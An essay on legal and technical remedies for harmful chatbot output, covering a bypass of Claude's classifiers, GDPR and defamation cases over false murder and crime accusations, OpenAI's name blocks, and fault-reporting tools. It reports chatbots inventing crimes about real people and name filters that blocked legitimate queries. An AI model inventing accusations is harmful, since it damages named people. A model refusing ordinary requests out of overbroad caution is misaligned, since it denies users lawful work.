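The remaining tests hardly help. Some requests have an obvious criminal purpose, but many draw on the same chemistry or computing knowledge that students, doctors and security staff need. Blocking all of them would prevent far more lawful use than refusing to undress people in photographs does. Takedown could remove instructions posted on a website, but a chatbot's operator has to act before the customer receives them.

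Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that classifiers diverted requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the US government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

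Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Whoever was right, the complaint was about a weakness in the safeguards, so it did not depend on a victim first finding a harmful answer. The response was also much broader than a takedown, because many people lost access for nearly three weeks to a service they used for unrelated work.

### A chatbot that repeats a false accusation

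False statements about people are a better test of the precedent, because the victim has a strong reason to complain but there may be no posted content for a platform to take down. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number of sons.

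Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) took his case to Norway's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate answers about Holmen. It also suggested a fine.

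Deleting the output would remove one saved conversation but wouldn't affect what the chatbot tells the next person who asks who Holmen is. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) gives the example of a workplace chatbot that invents a statement about an employee. The statement may not have existed anywhere before the chatbot produced it, so tools for correcting stored records may have nothing to correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) likewise objects that the GDPR's right to rectification assumes someone can locate the error.

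In a 2024 case, OpenAI said it could not correct even a wrong date of birth and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. By the time noyb publicised Holmen's case, ChatGPT no longer repeated the murder story. noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. If so, Holmen benefited from a general improvement to the product, and OpenAI may not have changed anything in response to his complaint.

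Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a man like Holmen each month, and 5% of its answers repeat a false accusation. If the operator deletes only the answer he reported, another 50 people will read the accusation the following month. A filter that catches 90% of those answers would cut that to five. The operator can't confirm that the filter works by asking the question once. Even if 100 test answers contain no accusation, the true rate could be almost 3%, or about 30 readers a month, and a differently worded question might produce a different rate.

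European data protection authorities have not settled how much repair the law requires, including whether an output filter alone can satisfy the duty of accuracy. In May 2024 their joint taskforce on ChatGPT said that technical difficulty does not excuse an operator from that duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the regulators' acceptance of output filters as a concession to the fact that deleting one answer doesn't correct the model.

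Holmen's complaint may eventually help answer that question. One year and eight months after filing it, noyb still listed it as pending, with Ireland's data protection authority now in charge. noyb had argued in the complaint that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model. A regulator's decision could protect people who never complained, but the process has already taken far longer than the 48 hours allowed for removing a sexual deepfake.

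### What notice changes in a defamation case

Courts have reached different conclusions about false accusations generated by AI systems. In the best-known American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint. The summary included a fabricated allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the court ruled for the company in May 2025.

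*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent grounds for the decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl knew the chatbot's limits and had been warned repeatedly. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, or that he had suffered damage he could recover money for. Only Riehl had received the answer, and he concluded it was false before acting on it.

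The decision therefore offers little guidance on an accusation that many people read and believe. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to offer more than limited lessons, but observes that such lawsuits have no future if warnings are enough to defeat them. Tedone doubts that courts will always give warnings so much weight, because people will rely on chatbots more as the technology improves. Even a prominent warning does not protect someone if a prospective employer ignores it.

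A clear complaint to the company might strengthen a later lawsuit, because the company could no longer claim that it didn't know about the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses a long-standing doctrine under which people can become liable for leaving their own online posts up after learning that the posts are defamatory. The doctrine fits chatbots imperfectly, since the company may have deleted the original answer and the model may then produce a similar one.

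James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google. He alleges that its AI Overviews, the summaries displayed with search results, included the claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them. A federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed that month. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, notifying Google did not stop the false statements.

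The activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over false AI statements, and in July 2026 the company lost its bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He is trying to prove actual malice, which means that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth. Judging by the title of Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), one of Starbuck's theories relies on incriminating statements that a chatbot allegedly made about its own maker. Such statements seem like poor evidence in a lawsuit about a chatbot's fabrications, and a dated complaint to Google with the company's reply would be much better.

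A Munich court went further in June 2026, treating AI Overviews as Google's own words and holding the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). If the ruling stands, Google would find it hard to claim the protection given to hosts of other people's statements. Search summaries are also closer to public posts than chatbot answers are, since Google may show similar text to many people who search for the same name.

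### Blocking a name

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, got a much faster response than Holmen. In 2023 he discovered that ChatGPT was generating false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been a whistleblower who exposed corporate misconduct. After he threatened to sue, OpenAI agreed to filter out the statements within his 28-day deadline, according to eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024).

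The filter seems to have covered far more than the bribery claim. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever certain names appeared, including Hood, David Mayer, David Faber, Guido Scorza and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Turley had written that ChatGPT defamed him. *Regulating Chatbot Output* describes a case in which ChatGPT accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article.

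404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, caused the error. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a fixed filter outside the model blocked its output before it reached users. Such a filter is easy to build and doesn't require retraining the model or deciding which statements about a person are true.

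A name filter also blocks many legitimate requests. A student could not ask about Zittrain's published work on internet governance, and questions about other people named Brian Hood were blocked too. A user who pasted in a long document might get an error because a list in it included one of the names. Hood presumably wanted ChatGPT to say correctly that he had been the whistleblower, but the filter prevented that as well.

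The filter also covered only the ChatGPT apps, according to Willison (2024), and not the API that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Those products could still have repeated an accusation after ChatGPT stopped. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" soon after the press noticed it, so at least one of the restrictions was easy to reverse.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. If so, OpenAI had much the same incentive as a platform that deletes a reported post without investigating. Blocking a name costs far less than defending a lawsuit, and users may never discover what the chatbot would have told them.

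A more precise filter would check each finished answer and block only those that link the person to the false accusation. ChatGPT could still describe Hood as a whistleblower. But the filter would need a record of which accusation is false, and the operator would have to update that record if the facts changed. The filter might also block a true answer about someone with the same name who had gone to prison for bribery.

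Search engines have used a narrower remedy since 2014, when the EU's highest court allowed people to ask them to remove certain results for their names. Google receives requests covering about 47,000 web addresses a month, and 84% come from private individuals, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). Privacy is weighed against the public interest for each address. The web page stays online, and other results about the person still appear. This remedy requires a specific address to remove, which a newly generated answer does not have.

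### One output or a repeatable fault

An operator can delete a saved conversation as soon as someone complains about it. But if the complaint is that a chatbot keeps producing the same accusation, the operator has to reproduce the fault, change the filter or the model, and test the result to stop it from recurring.

| | Complaint about one output | Complaint about a repeatable fault |
|---|---|---|
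| What the operator needs | The output and its location | The request, the product version and evidence that the result recurs |
| Who can report it | Usually the person harmed | Anyone who can reproduce it |
| What the operator does | Deletes or hides the output | Changes the filter or model, then tests it |
| How to confirm that it worked | Check the address | Repeat the request many times, in different wordings |
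| Whom it protects | People who would have seen that output | Everyone affected by the same fault |

Anyone who can reproduce a fault can report it, so this kind of complaint is useful even when no victim knows about the output. A researcher who finds that a chatbot explains how to make a weapon can alert the operator before anyone uses the explanation. The approach also suits harmful advice. If a man's family finds dangerous medical advice in his chatbot conversations, deleting the conversations won't help him, but the operator might be able to stop the chatbot from giving others the same advice.

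In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Hacker, Engel and Mauer made an early proposal to extend the core content rules of the EU's Digital Services Act, including its notice procedure and system of trusted flaggers, to large generative models. Trusted flaggers are expert organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise. They could be especially useful for chatbots, because a charity that receives ten complaints may be able to tell that they all describe the same fault.

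The Act would need to be extended because it was written for services that transmit or store information for their users, while a chatbot composes its own answers. Some products may already be partly covered. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's search feature may count as a search engine, and that OpenAI has taken steps to comply on that basis. According to the paper, operators will probably need both automated detection and human reports, especially from trusted flaggers.

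*Regulating Chatbot Output* expects a compulsory procedure to bring operators many vague complaints. It argues that companies already have a reason to provide feedback tools, since dissatisfied customers can easily switch to a competitor. That incentive works for errors that customers notice and care about, but less well for false accusations, because the person accused is often not the customer who receives the answer. A legal duty could also exclude the vaguest complaints by covering only specified types of harmful outputs that the operator can reproduce.

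The companies' terms currently offer little help. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that generators' terms make the user solely responsible for outputs, although the company determines how the model works. A customer who gets a bad result can do little except reword the request. Someone falsely accused in a chatbot's output may never have agreed to those terms.

### A common form for reporting faults

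Longpre and others (2025) argued that the system for reporting AI faults was hard to use and did not connect different companies' procedures. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a reporting tool informed by that work. They define a flaw as any behaviour or set of conditions that could allow a violation of a safety or security policy, or another undesirable effect, and an incident as an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. This distinction allows people to report a problem before it harms anyone.

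In a comparison of 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, the shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Researchers often didn't know where to send a report, and there was little evidence that AI companies passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine the remaining questions on the form, which has six required fields in all. The person can then send one standardised report to several companies, security agencies and databases. This could be important for instructions for crime, because someone who can't get them from one chatbot may try another.

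The question about abuse material protects the person reporting, who might break the law by keeping or submitting a picture as evidence. FLARE-AI directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. For other flaws, people can download their report without leaving a copy on the server, which reduces the risk of creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

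Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and asked security researchers to try early versions of the tool with real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool also does not require companies to fix anything. A form for specialists may be too technical for someone like Holmen, although an organisation such as noyb could complete it for him.

Some jurisdictions legally require companies to repair faults in their AI systems. China's rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and correct the model through further training. In the EU, people can complain to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and those authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system. But the Act does not give people a right to sue, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, so a victim has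 to rely on the regulator to act.

Perez (2026) found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no intervention to stop the system in about 80% of them. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for harms caused by information, and mostly technical ability for physical harms and systems that act on their own. The incident results are approximate because the classification was automated, but they suggest that a duty to respond to complaints would help more with false accusations than with an AI agent that nobody can stop.

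### How far people want to extend the precedent

Some campaigners see sexual deepfakes as a reason to regulate much more than the sites that host them. In a February 2024 open letter, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", AI researchers, artists and public figures called for criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them. They also wanted developers and distributors to prevent their audio and visual products from making such deepfakes, and to be liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around.

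The letter covered fraud and political deception as well as sexual images. Its main argument applies well to fraudulent impersonation, because the victim of a cloned voice can't wait for a takedown, and the public loses little if a voice service refuses to imitate people without their permission. The argument is a weaker precedent for text. A developer can block its image generator from undressing strangers, but a chatbot that refused to discuss accusations against real people would be useless for much of journalism, history and law.

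Civil-liberties groups worry about this kind of expansion. They fear that the TAKE IT DOWN Act will lead to over-removal, and that risk would be greater if a similar duty covered false statements, because powerful people often call true accusations false. A politician could report every answer that mentions a corruption inquiry, and an operator penalized only for leaving answers up would have little reason to defend them. Readers who never received an answer could not appeal its removal.

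China's repair duty could make a company stop its chatbot from accusing an innocent man of murder, but the same rules prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. Who decides what counts as illegal matters more as companies become better able to suppress a kind of answer. In the United States, the NO FAKES bill, introduced in Congress in April 2025, would extend takedown to realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance, whether or not they are sexual. It has exceptions for uses such as news and parody, but a platform would have to judge whether an exception applies.

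These critics have a strong case against applying the 48-hour rule to disputed statements about public figures, but a weaker one against a duty to investigate an invented murder conviction, which a company can check against public records. Even then, the company should correct only the false statement and let people challenge the correction, or it may end up with something like OpenAI's blocks on names.

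Other researchers think the precedent covers too little. Ding and colleagues object that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty covers only distribution channels. This objection is even stronger for general-purpose models, since a harmful answer may never be posted on a platform. Perez wants operators to keep the ability to stop AI agents, public authorities to have emergency powers, and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence. Longpre and colleagues emphasise that one flaw can affect many companies' models, so if only the company that received the report fixes it, the others may remain exposed.

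The campaigners and these researchers both want companies to act before someone is harmed, but they would measure success differently. A developer could satisfy the open letter by ensuring its product rarely creates harmful deepfakes. Perez's proposals concern agents that can delete files or attack other computers. The danger there comes from the agent's actions, and there may be no harmful picture or text to block.
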